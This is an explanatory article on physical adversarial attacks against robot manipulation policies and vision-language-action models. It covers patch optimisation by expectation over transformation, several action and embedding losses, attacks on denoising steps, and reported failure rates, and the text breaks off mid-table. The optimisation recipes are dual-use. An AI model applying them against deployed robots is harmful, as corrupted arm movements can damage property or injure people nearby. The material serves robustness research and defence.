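# Adversarial patches, textures and object placement against robot manipulation policies that map camera images to actions

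## What is a visuomotor policy, and how can the scene be used to attack it?

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that maps camera images, often together with readings of the robot's joint positions, directly to robot actions. Researchers train these policies for manipulation tasks such as moving a can from one bin to another, hanging a tool on a hook or folding a shirt. In an older design, one program finds the object in the image and a second, handwritten program decides how to grasp it. A visuomotor policy does not divide the work this way, so anyone who can change the scene in front of the camera can change the input to the whole system. An adversarial attack uses a pattern or an arrangement of objects to make the network output wrong actions, even though a person could easily do the task in the same scene.

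### From camera image to arm movement

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle in which many of these policies run. The policy takes the most recent camera images and predicts a short sequence of future actions, called the action chunk. The robot executes the first part of the chunk without using new images, and then the policy takes new images and predicts again. Executing too little of each chunk can make the arm jitter because consecutive predictions disagree, while executing too much makes the robot react late. In Chi and colleagues' tests, executing eight steps worked best on most tasks. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a far larger model, predicts 16 steps at a time on one common benchmark and also executes eight. At the ten commands a second that Chi and colleagues sent to their real robot, eight steps would last 0.8 seconds.

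Most manipulation policies learn by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded actions from the recorded images. (Some policies instead learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, and a few of the attacks below target those.) Behaviour cloning has difficulty when people handle the same situation in different ways. To push a T-shaped block, the arm can go round it on the left or the right, and a network that learns the average of the two will steer into the block.

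A diffusion policy avoids the averaging because it generates a chunk from random noise, and different noise can lead to different valid chunks. It starts from a chunk of pure Gaussian noise, $A_t^K$, and removes noise in $K$ steps until it reaches a usable chunk, $A_t^0$:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is a network that estimates how much noise the chunk still contains. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much of that estimate each step subtracts, $\alpha$ rescales the result, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Training adds known noise to a demonstrated chunk and penalises the squared error of the network's estimate. The policy computes $O_t$, the encoding of the camera images, once and uses it in all $K$ denoising steps, so a pattern in the scene that distorts $O_t$ affects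 every step.

Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that usually needs fewer steps. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$, with intermediate points $A^\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, and teaches a network $v_\theta$ the velocity along that line, $A - \epsilon$. At run time the policy starts from noise and follows the learned velocity in $N$ steps:

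$$A^{\tau + 1/N} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, O_t)$$

*ScaleVLA* uses four such steps per chunk. Some papers, including *SEAM* (2026), reverse the time convention, going from noise at 1 to the action at 0.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction, and most VLA models build on a network already trained on pictures and text. *ActionCache* (2026) divides them by how they produce actions. Autoregressive models turn each action into discrete tokens and predict these one after another, while diffusion-based models, many of which now use flow matching, generate a whole continuous chunk of actions. OpenVLA, an open model that many papers attack, predicts tokens. Each of its actions consists of three changes of position, three of rotation and a gripper state, and the model sorts every position or rotation value into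 one of 256 bins (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2024). Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that pushes a prediction into the next bin makes the network misclassify but barely changes the arm's movement. Among flow-matching models, *π0* (2024) is a frequent reference point, and *DRIFT* (2026) presents a patch attack on it and its successor π0.5.

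### Attacks that change the scene, and attacks that change the image

A physical attack changes the scene without altering the robot's software. The attacker can print an adversarial patch, a confined pattern optimised to change the network's output, and lay it on the table or stick it to an object. The attacker can also use an adversarial texture, an optimised pattern wrapped around a three-dimensional object, or place ordinary objects where they disrupt the policy.

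A patch needs only a sheet of paper, but it is flat. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Patch* that it looks smaller and distorted when a camera on the robot's hand views it from the side. They instead texture a mustard bottle, which shows a usable surface from any direction. Rearranging objects needs no printing and, in principle, no knowledge of the network's weights. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that rearranged the objects in a workspace to disrupt motion planners, the software that computes a path for the arm. Whether this also works on learned policies is a separate question.

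A digital overlay is a patch pasted into the camera image in software. It would require breaking into the robot's computer or network, and an attacker with that access could do more than add a patch. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) tested attacks on both the camera stream and the scene. For the camera stream, they changed every pixel by at most 3% of its range, using either a new perturbation for each image or one fixed perturbation for all of them. For the scene, they optimised a patch covering about 5% of the image by pasting it into recorded training images with random shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. They then tested it as the surface of a thin box placed at random on a simulated table.

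A paper can compute a patch with an overlay and still test it in a scene, and the test matters more. An overlaid patch keeps its colours, and the gripper never hides it. A rendered patch is subject to perspective and occlusion, as the simulator models them. Only a printed patch in front of a real camera is also affected by the printer's colour errors and the light in the room. Chen and colleagues tested their patches only in simulation.

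### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the victim policy to find how each pixel of the pattern should change to make the output worse. Chen and colleagues assume this access, as do Lee and colleagues in their main experiments. A black-box attacker cannot compute these gradients, and usually optimises the pattern on another policy in the hope that it also works on the victim.

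An attacker's access to the workspace is separate from access to the policy's weights. Lee and colleagues imagine a malicious object that arrives in a shipment and ends up in front of a warehouse robot. The attacker controls only that object and can't choose where it lands or what the robot is doing at the time.

An untargeted attack only has to make the task fail, while a targeted attack has to produce behaviour that the attacker chose, such as moving the arm towards the mustard bottle instead of the soup can it should reach. Papers also use "targeted" to describe how a pattern is computed. Chen and colleagues' targeted attack on the camera stream pushes the policy towards one fixed action, but they report the success rate on the original task, and a fall in that rate doesn't establish that the arm moved as the attacker wished. Lee and colleagues separately count how often the arm goes to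 the textured object.

### How researchers count success

Most experiments run in simulation, on a few shared test beds. robomimic is a set of five tasks with human demonstrations, from lifting a block to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task, and researchers use it mostly for VLA models. SIMPLER rebuilds real-robot test set-ups in simulation, so researchers don't need the robot to evaluate policies trained on real recordings.

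A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start position to success or time-out. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts in which the policy succeeds with no attack present. The attack success rate is the share in which the attack reaches its goal, but papers differ in which rollouts they include. Wang and colleagues count all failures under attack and list the clean failure rate separately, which ranges from 11.6% on LIBERO's Object suite to 46.3% on its Long suite. A patch that raises the failure rate on the Long suite to 100% therefore adds 53.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues count only starts that the clean policy can solve, over 500 episodes per setting, so the attack contributes to every failure they count. If a paper gives only a clean success rate $C$ and a success rate under attack $S$, then $(C-S)/C$ approximates Lee and colleagues' measure, assuming the attack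 never rescues a rollout that would have failed.

Neither way of counting distinguishes an adversarial pattern from an unfamiliar object that happens to distract the policy. To tell them apart, researchers use a random-pattern control, which fills the same area with noise. Some of Chen and colleagues' patch results show how much the choice of measure matters. These results cover two diffusion policies, one built on a convolutional network (CNN) and one on a transformer. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

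| robomimic task, policy | Clean success | With noise patch | With optimised patch | Clean successes lost | Drop beyond the noise patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, CNN | 98% | 90% | 16% | 84% | 74 points |
| Tool Hang, CNN | 80% | 56% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| Tool Hang, transformer | 86% | 12% | 2% | 98% | 10 points |

On the Can task, the optimisation caused nearly all the damage. On Tool Hang with the transformer, a square of noise did almost as well as the attack, although the attack looks even stronger there by the usual measure. The 8-point gap in the middle row is four rollouts out of 50, which could easily be chance.

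Some papers also measure errors in single actions. Lee and colleagues record how far the attack shifts the predicted translation and rotation. Wang and colleagues divide the deviation in each dimension by the largest possible deviation in that dimension, then average the results. These measurements help explain why an attack works, but a large error in one action does not necessarily make the task fail.

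### Where these attacks came from

Adversarial patches and textures both come from image classification. Early adversarial examples changed every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to notice, and many stopped working when photographed from a different angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised a pattern for its average effect over many random viewpoints and lighting conditions. Most later physical attacks use some form of this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT). Their best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various angles, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the figure was 59.

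Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. They made a single sticker that would cause a classifier to report "toaster" in any picture and at any position, by maximising the average probability of that label over random images, places, sizes and rotations. A classifier that was 97% confident it saw a banana on a table became 99% confident it saw a toaster once the sticker was placed beside the banana. In a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth, where it worked much better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. Against a third-party phone app, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the view.

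Researchers began using patches against robot arms a few years later. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) attacked a UR10e, an industrial arm set up to take a card from a person's hand, by sticking a printed patch on the card. The attack succeeded in 90% of 20 untargeted attempts and in 25% of 20 attempts to make the gripper close on the person's hand. The system was not a visuomotor policy, because an object detector located the card and hand-written logic moved the arm. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested printed perturbations on a real robot with a learned controller, and believed they were the first to do so for that class of system. Chen and colleagues attacked diffusion policies with patches in 2024, and Wang and colleagues attacked VLA models, in simulation and on a physical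 arm. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attacks five policies in simulation and also tests printed patches on a real robot.

An attacker has to mislead a robot through a whole rollout, on images that the robot's own movements keep changing. Brown and colleagues' sticker had to fool a classifier only once, on one photograph. A robomimic rollout can last 400 steps on the Can task and 700 on Tool Hang, and a policy that executes eight steps per chunk takes new images up to 50 times on Can. In each of them the arm has moved, and the patch may have changed size or be hidden behind the gripper. One bad chunk may do no harm if the next image lets the policy correct itself. Jia and colleagues met a simple version of this problem, because their gripper closed only when the detected position had held still for two seconds, so a patch that worked in a single frame would not make it close. Errors can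 also build on one another, as *VLAGuard* (2026) stresses, because a wrong movement leads to a scene that the policy may never have met in training.

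## How is a printed patch optimised against a robot policy?

Optimising an adversarial patch is like training a neural network, except that the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the patch's pixels. The attacker feeds the policy many images that contain the patch, measures how far its output is from the output the attacker wants, and adjusts the pixels to reduce that distance. A printed patch cannot change during a rollout, so the same pattern has to work on every image the robot takes.

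### The optimisation loop

An attacker who can compute gradients through the policy repeats six steps, usually tens of thousands of times:

1. Draw a small batch of camera images, typically from recorded demonstrations, along with the action the demonstrator took in each.
2. Pick a random transformation for each image, such as a position, a rotation or a shear, and paste the transformed patch into the image.
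3. Run the policy on the altered images.
4. Compute a loss, a single number that falls as the output approaches what the attacker wants.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the patch.
6. Move every pixel a small step against its gradient, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

In symbols, pasting replaces part of the image $x$ with the transformed patch $t(\delta)$:

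$$A(x,\delta,t) = (1-m_t)\odot x + m_t\odot t(\delta)$$

The mask $m_t$ equals 1 where the patch lands and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a policy $F$, a demonstrated action $y$ and a loss $L$, the attacker looks for the patch

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in[0,1]^{h\times w\times 3}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim X,\ t\sim T}\Big[L\big(F(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images in $X$ and all transformations in $T$. Averaging over transformations is the expectation over transformation (EOT) method of Athalye and colleagues. Brown and colleagues also averaged over images so that the patch would work against any background.

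The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from a new random sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for their three-dimensional objects, but because rendering was slow, they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next. The attacker must also propagate the gradient back through the transformation to the patch. This is easy for rotation, scaling and shear, because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of original patch pixels, and the same weights distribute the gradient among them.

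Steps 5 and 6 together are projected gradient descent:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta L\big)$$

The descent part moves the pixels by a step of size $\eta$, and the projection part returns any value outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed value. For a patch, projection only means clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. An attack that must stay invisible has a much smaller allowed set, because no pixel may move far from the original picture. Brown and colleagues used such a constraint for patches that had to resemble a given image.

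Clipping keeps pixel values within the range a screen can show, but a printer can reproduce only some of those colours. Brown and colleagues did not restrict their patch to printable colours and suspected this was one reason it did poorly against a phone app.

An attacker can optimise a patch on images from outside the victim's workspace. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), an early study of patches against VLA models, defined four levels of attacker access. At the lowest, the attacker had only the general vision-language model on which the victim was built, 5,000 ordinary photographs and 200 general questions about images. At the highest, the attacker had the victim itself and a further 2,000 images and 200 prompts from robot manipulation. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) object that existing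 attacks assume access to a complete recording of the task. Their attacker sees only the start of a rollout, computes one patch from it and leaves that patch in place for all later frames.

An attacker without gradients can replace step 5 with trial and error. In the black-box version of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker submits images and instructions to the policy and sees only the actions it returns.

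### A four-pixel example

Suppose a policy computes a single output, the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres, as a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. Positive numbers mean movement to the right. The table is black, so its pixels are 0 and add nothing to the sum. The attacker has a patch of four pixels and wants the gripper to go as far right as possible, because a glass stands 1.5 centimetres to the right of its path.

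The patch can land on the left or right side of the table. The policy multiplies its four pixels by the weights (4, −3, 1, −2) on the left and (−3, 4, 2, −1) on the right. An attacker who knew the patch would land on the left would do best to turn on only the two pixels with positive weights. The resulting patch, (1, 0, 1, 0), shifts the gripper by 4 + 1 = 5 centimetres on the left, but by −3 + 2 = −1 centimetre on the right, away from the glass.

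To find the best patch for both places, the attacker averages the weights to get (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) and turns on every pixel with a positive average.

| Patch | Shift on the left side | Shift on the right side | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), best for the left side | +5 cm | −1 cm | 2 cm |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), best for the right side | −2 cm | +6 cm | 2 cm |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), best for the average | +2 cm | +3 cm | 2.5 cm |

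Only the last patch works in both places, making the robot hit the glass from either one. It is weaker in each place than the patch made for that place, because it has to work in both.

Projected gradient descent gives the same answer. For a linear policy, the gradient of the shift is the weights. Starting from a grey patch with every pixel at 0.5, and moving each pixel 0.25 in the direction of the averaged gradient's sign, the attacker reaches (1, 1, 1, 0) in two steps, and clipping holds it there. If the attacker instead samples one placement per step, the last two pixels still settle because their gradients have the same sign for both placements, but the first two never settle because each goes up for one placement and down for the other. Real attacks therefore average over a batch of images and transformations, or take many small steps.

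The robustness of an EOT patch depends on which transformations the attacker samples and how often each one occurs. If the attacker draws the left side 90% of the time, the averaged weights become (3.3, −2.3, 1.1, −1.9) and the best patch is again (1, 0, 1, 0), which sends the gripper the wrong way whenever the patch is on the right.

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Their flat images had to work under rotation, rescaling and noise, and their three-dimensional objects also had to work under changes of viewpoint and lighting. The objects needed a perturbation about a hundred times larger, by a measure of visible colour difference, and still produced the chosen label less often,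 in 83.4% of views compared with 96.4% for the flat images. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a patch far larger than the single altered pixel that can fool a classifier on one small image.

### Losses on the action

The loss in step 4 determines which errors the patch is optimised to cause. Wang and colleagues compared four losses on OpenVLA, which predicts a probability for each of 256 bins in each of its seven action dimensions.

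The simplest loss, taken from image classification, lowers the probability of the correct action bin, regardless of which bin replaces it. A patch can therefore succeed by this measure when it shifts the prediction only to the next bin, which barely moves the arm. Wang and colleagues call this the untargeted manipulation attack (UMA) and use it as a baseline.

Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) uses the size of the error instead. For each dimension $i$, it finds the end of the allowed range that lies farther from the demonstrated action, $y_i^{\text{far}}$. If the demonstrator moved at +0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, this is −1, full speed the other way. A policy that picks the most probable bin changes its output in jumps, which gives a poor gradient, so the attack uses the average of all bin positions weighted by their probabilities:

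$$L_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{b} P_i(b)\,\tfrac{b}{256} - y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here $P_i(b)$ is the probability of bin $b$ when the patch is in the image, and $y_i^{\text{far}}$ is on the same normalised scale as the bins.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) works on the three position outputs only. With $\hat p$ for the movement under attack and $p$ for the demonstrated movement, the attacker minimises

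$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\frac{\hat p\cdot p}{\lVert\hat p\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\lVert\hat p - p\rVert_2}\Big]$$

The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two movements and is smallest when they point in opposite directions. The second term shrinks as the distance between the movements grows. Wang and colleagues tried four pairs of settings and chose $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

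The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) raises the probability of a bin the attacker chooses. In the main tests the chosen value was 0, so that the arm would stop moving along or turning about a given axis.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues used a patch that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, about 50 × 50 pixels. They randomly sheared the patch by up to 0.2 and rotated it by up to 30, presumably degrees. (The published supplement lists these two numbers in the opposite order, but a shear factor of 30 would make the patch unrecognisable.) They took 50 steps on each batch of six images, with new random transformations at every step, and used 2,000 batches, for 100,000 steps in total. Taking more steps per batch increased the action errors, but beyond a point the gain slowed while training time kept growing. The optimisation ran on a single data-centre graphics processor.

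Wang and colleagues made one set of patches using the OpenVLA version trained on LIBERO's Long suite and that suite's simulated images. They made the other set using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. They label the results for this second set "physical", but they tested both sets in simulation, on four OpenVLA versions, one for each LIBERO suite. They ran each task 50 times.

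All the attacks in the table target the three position outputs. The table gives failure rates in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the average deviation from the demonstrated movement as a percentage of the largest possible deviation.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 | |
| Random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 | |
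| From simulated images: UMA | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.5 | 11.4 |
| From simulated images: UADA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17.9 |
| From simulated images: UPA | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 14.5 |
| From simulated images: TMA, target 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| From real images: UMA | 96.6 | 56.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| From real images: UADA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.7 |
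| From real images: UPA | 95.6 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 72.8 | 70.7 | 26.9 |
| From real images: TMA, target 0 | 96.4 | 83.6 | 74.4 | 91.8 | 86.6 | |

The noise patch raises the average failure rate by under five points, so the optimised pattern causes nearly all of the increase in failures. For patches optimised on simulated images, the choice of loss hardly matters, since even the baseline, a loss borrowed from classification, produces patches that make 99.5% of rollouts fail. For patches optimised on real images, UADA reaches a 100% failure rate, compared with 78.8% for the baseline. UPA does worse than the baseline on both kinds of image. The simulated images came only from the Long suite, but the patches optimised on them also worked against the versions of OpenVLA trained for the other three suites.

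These patches were digital overlays, tested under easier conditions than a printed patch would face. Wang and colleagues pasted them into the camera image at one fixed pixel position per suite, chosen so that the patch would not cover the objects or the robot, and did not rotate or distort them during the test.

A larger patch gives the optimisation more pixels to change. In an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, a patch made using real images to stop movement along one axis caused 72.4% of rollouts to fail when it covered 3% of the image, 89.1% at 5%, 92.4% at 7% and 93.6% at 10%. In the published version's larger test, the 5% setting caused only 68.7% of rollouts to fail, so the upward trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

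For the real-robot test, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e arm with a two-finger gripper and a single fixed webcam with a shoulder view. The tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put a carrot into a bowl and turn a pot upright. They included only cases that the policy could solve without a patch, so the failure rate without a patch is zero by construction. With a UADA patch, about 43% of 100 trials failed, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. They report no real-robot result for a noise patch, so it is unclear how many of these failures any brightly coloured square would have caused.

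### Why a larger action error can mean fewer failures

Within each half of the table, UPA produces a larger action error than UMA but causes fewer rollouts to fail. For patches from real images, UPA has an action error of 26.9% and a failure rate of 70.7%, compared with 23.8% and 78.8% for UMA. The two halves are not comparable because Wang and colleagues measured the error on different images. They attribute the larger errors on real recordings to the greater variety of those recordings.

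One reason for the mismatch is that some movements do not matter to the task. When Wang and colleagues used simulated images and TMA to stop movement along any one of the three position axes, more than 99% of rollouts failed. Stopping rotation about the x-axis made 67.6% fail, and only 37.4% on the Object suite. Their supplement shows the arm picking up a bowl and placing it correctly despite the patch, because a bowl looks the same from all sides and a gripper that cannot turn can still grasp it.

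The size of an error can also be misleading, because errors add up over a rollout only if they point the same way. Suppose a patch pushes the gripper 0.5 centimetres to the right at each of ten steps. Without correction, the gripper ends up 5 centimetres off and misses the object. If another patch pushes it 1 centimetre to the right and 1 centimetre to the left in turn, the error at each step is twice as large, but after ten steps the gripper is where it should be. An error measured on single recorded images doesn't show whether the errors will add up or cancel. With this measure, a wrong movement in empty space also counts the same as one at the moment the fingers close.

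Wang and colleagues optimised patches to make the robot move along one axis at a target speed. With simulated images, a target of zero, meaning no movement along that axis, made 99.5% of rollouts fail. Half-speed targets in the two directions made 82.5% and 87.8% fail, and full-speed targets 78.4% and 74.2%. The full-speed targets may have caused fewer failures partly because the patch controlled the action less accurately, as the predicted action missed them by about twice as much as it missed the half-speed targets.

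### A loss on the image embedding

All four of these losses need gradients through the entire policy. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that requirement in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) needs gradients only through the visual encoder, the first part of the network. The encoder divides the image into small tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the policy receives the scene only through these embeddings, so an attacker who distorts them enough does not need to know what comes after.

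EDPA combines two losses, which the attacker maximises. The contrastive loss compares the embeddings of the clean image, $\mathbf p_1,\dots,\mathbf p_N$, with those of the same image with the patch, $\mathbf p'_1,\dots,\mathbf p'_N$:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p'_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is large when a tile's clean embedding resembles its own patched embedding more than those of other tiles. Maximising the loss makes the fraction small, so a tile's patched embedding no longer closely matches its clean one relative to other tiles. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the comparison separates similar tiles from dissimilar ones.

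The alignment loss measures how the patch changes the match between the image and the instruction. With $\mathbf w_1,\dots,\mathbf w_M$ for the embeddings of the instruction's words, it is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf w_j)-\cos(\mathbf p'_i,\mathbf w_j)\big|$$

A patch that raises this loss disturbs the match between the word "bowl" and the tiles that show the bowl. Xu and colleagues scaled the contrastive and alignment losses to a similar size, then weighted them 0.8 and 0.2. (The paper prints the two formulas under each other's headings, so the names here follow what each formula computes.) They used 50 × 50 pixel patches, batches of 16 images, a step size of 2/255 and up to 50,000 steps.

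| Loss | Which weights the attacker needs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| UMA | Whole policy | Demonstrated actions and the way the policy divides them into bins |
| UADA | Whole policy | The same, plus the numerical order and limits of the bins |
| UPA | Whole policy | Demonstrated movements and which outputs control position |
| TMA | Whole policy | The bins and a chosen action, but no demonstrated actions |
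| EDPA | Image encoder and the part that embeds the instruction | Images and instructions, but no actions |

EDPA, the attack that requires the least knowledge, did at least as well as the others on OpenVLA. Xu and colleagues tested 50 rollouts of each LIBERO task with three random seeds, and every EDPA rollout failed on all four suites. The average failure rate was 25.3% without a patch and 46.7% with a noise patch. They also reran UADA and UPA, which both averaged a 97.4% failure rate. The reruns roughly confirm the results of Wang and colleagues, but the noise patch added 21 points to the failure rate, compared with five in Wang and colleagues' tests. Both teams used the same patch size, so the difference may come from the patch's position. Wang and colleagues picked positions that kept the objects in view, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important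 objects during optimisation.

The attack was weaker on two policies that also use a wrist camera: OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained variant of OpenVLA, and the flow-matching model π0.

| Policy | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

These are failure rates averaged over the four suites, calculated from the suite results that Xu and colleagues report. Even the lower numbers may overstate the danger from a real patch, because they pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single sheet of paper would have to work in both views at once. The results do establish that an attacker can harm a flow-matching policy without ever computing a gradient through the part that generates the actions. (Other attacks put the loss on the denoising process itself.)

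The attacker did not need images of the victim's task either. Xu and colleagues computed patches on the Spatial suite and tested them on the other three suites. OpenVLA failed in every rollout, and π0 failed in 30.3% of rollouts on Object, 42.7% on Goal and 71.9% on Long, close to the results with patches made for those suites.

To see how the patch affects the policy, Xu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each instruction word draws on each part of the image. Without a patch, attention was mostly on the robot arm and the relevant objects. A noise patch in the top-left corner changed little. With the optimised patch in the same corner, attention in the first and last layers concentrated on the patch, leaving much less on the objects. These plots cover a few sample words on one model, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines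 an output.

Both teams noticed that the patches look like parts of a robot arm, although the losses don't reward this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy has learned to rely on how one robot looks from one camera position, so a picture of an extra joint misleads it. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the visual encoder, which saw the arm in nearly every training image. They point out that π0, which was trained with wrist images from the beginning, resisted the attack best, whereas OpenVLA-OFT received them only at a late stage. This is weak support because the two policies differ in many other ways.

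With a loss on the embedding, the attacker cannot target a particular action, because they cannot tell which distortion of the embedding would, for example, move the arm left. The patch may also distort features that the rest of the policy hardly uses. Xu and colleagues found that the failure rate on π0 rose clearly as they gave more weight to the contrastive loss and less to the alignment loss, while on OpenVLA any mixture of the two worked. They had expected the alignment loss to be less useful on some models, because not every VLA model relies much on the match between words and image.

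*One Patch, Many Policies* places the loss closer to the output, on the internal representation of the action expert, the part of the network that turns the encoded scene into actions. The attacker maximises the difference between this representation with and without the patch. This does not require specifying a wrong action, so the attacker can optimise one patch over tasks that need quite different movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises patches to transfer to other policies and uses the same average over frames and random placements.

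## Does generating actions by denoising protect a policy?

OpenVLA, the main target of Wang and colleagues' losses, picks the most probable action bin, so the same image and instruction always give the same action. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start each chunk of actions from random noise and run a network several times to turn that noise into movements. This process can make an attack slow and weak if its loss depends on the finished action, but it gives little protection against an attacker who computes the loss on a single denoising step.

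### What denoising changes for the attacker

The starting noise differs from one chunk to the next, so a pattern that works for one noise sample may fail for another. It also makes the gradient at each optimisation step partly random. Defences that deliberately added randomness to image classifiers posed the same problem, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains how to get round it. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

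$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f(x,\epsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_x f(x,\epsilon)\big]$$

The attacker can draw new random values at every optimization step and average over them across many small steps, just as expectation over transformation averages over random placements. This randomness makes the attack take more computation but does not prevent it.

A longer denoising chain also makes the attack take more computation and memory. To differentiate the finished action chunk, the attacker has to run all $K$ denoising steps, store the intermediate values from each, and backpropagate through all of them.

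An untargeted loss is also less reliable against a policy that can produce several valid chunks. Suppose the policy would push the T-shaped block round the left side, and the attacker optimises a pattern to move the output as far as possible from that chunk. The new chunk may go round the right side, which is a large error by the attacker's measure but still completes the task. A targeted loss avoids this problem because it pulls the policy towards one particular bad chunk.

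These obstacles all arise after the policy has encoded the camera image, a step that involves no noise.

### A loss on a single denoising step

Chen and colleagues started from the obvious loss, which compares the finished chunk with a good one. Let $x'$ be the camera image with the attacker's pattern in it, $\pi$ the whole policy, and $A^0$ a good chunk, either recorded or generated from the clean image. The attacker minimises

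$$L_{\text{chain}} = -\big\lVert \pi(x') - A^0\big\rVert^2$$

and the gradient has to pass through the whole chain. Their alternative reuses the loss that trained the policy, the squared error of its estimate of the noise. Training can add the noise for any denoising step $k$, written $\varepsilon^k$, to a chunk directly, so it never runs the chain. The attacker does the same, except that the weights stay fixed, the image changes, and the aim is to make the estimate worse:

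$$L_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k,\,\varepsilon^k}\Big\lVert \varepsilon_\theta\big(O(x'),\,A^0+\varepsilon^k,\,k\big)-\varepsilon^k\Big\rVert^2$$

Each gradient now passes through the image encoder, $O$, and one run of the denoising network. The attacker draws a new $k$ and new noise at every optimisation step, so the optimisation also averages over both across steps.

A wrong noise estimate leads to a wrong chunk because every denoising step subtracts part of the estimate. Take a chunk with only one number in it. The right action is to move 2 centimetres, and the noise adds 3, so the network receives 5. With a clean image it estimates the noise as 3, and subtracting that gives 2. If the attacker's pattern lowers the estimate to 1, the squared error is 4 and the subtraction gives 4 centimetres. (A real policy subtracts only a fraction at each step, and repeats.)

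For the targeted version, the attacker replaces $A^0$ with a chosen chunk and drops the minus sign, so that the network learns nothing new but is led by the image to estimate the noise added to that chunk. Suppose the attacker wants a movement of −1 centimetre and the right movement for the clean image is 2 centimetres. Adding noise of 3 to −1 gives 2, so with the clean image the network estimates almost no noise. The attacker changes the image until the estimate rises to 3, and subtracting 3 from 2 then gives −1.

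Chen and colleagues compared the losses on Lift, the easiest robomimic task, using a transformer-based diffusion policy. They attacked the camera stream, computing a new perturbation for each image in 50 gradient steps. They also ran the chain loss with DDIM, a sampler that produces the finished chunk in fewer steps, in this case eight. They measured success rates over 50 rollouts per setting.

| Loss | Time per attack | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted |
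|---|---|---|---|
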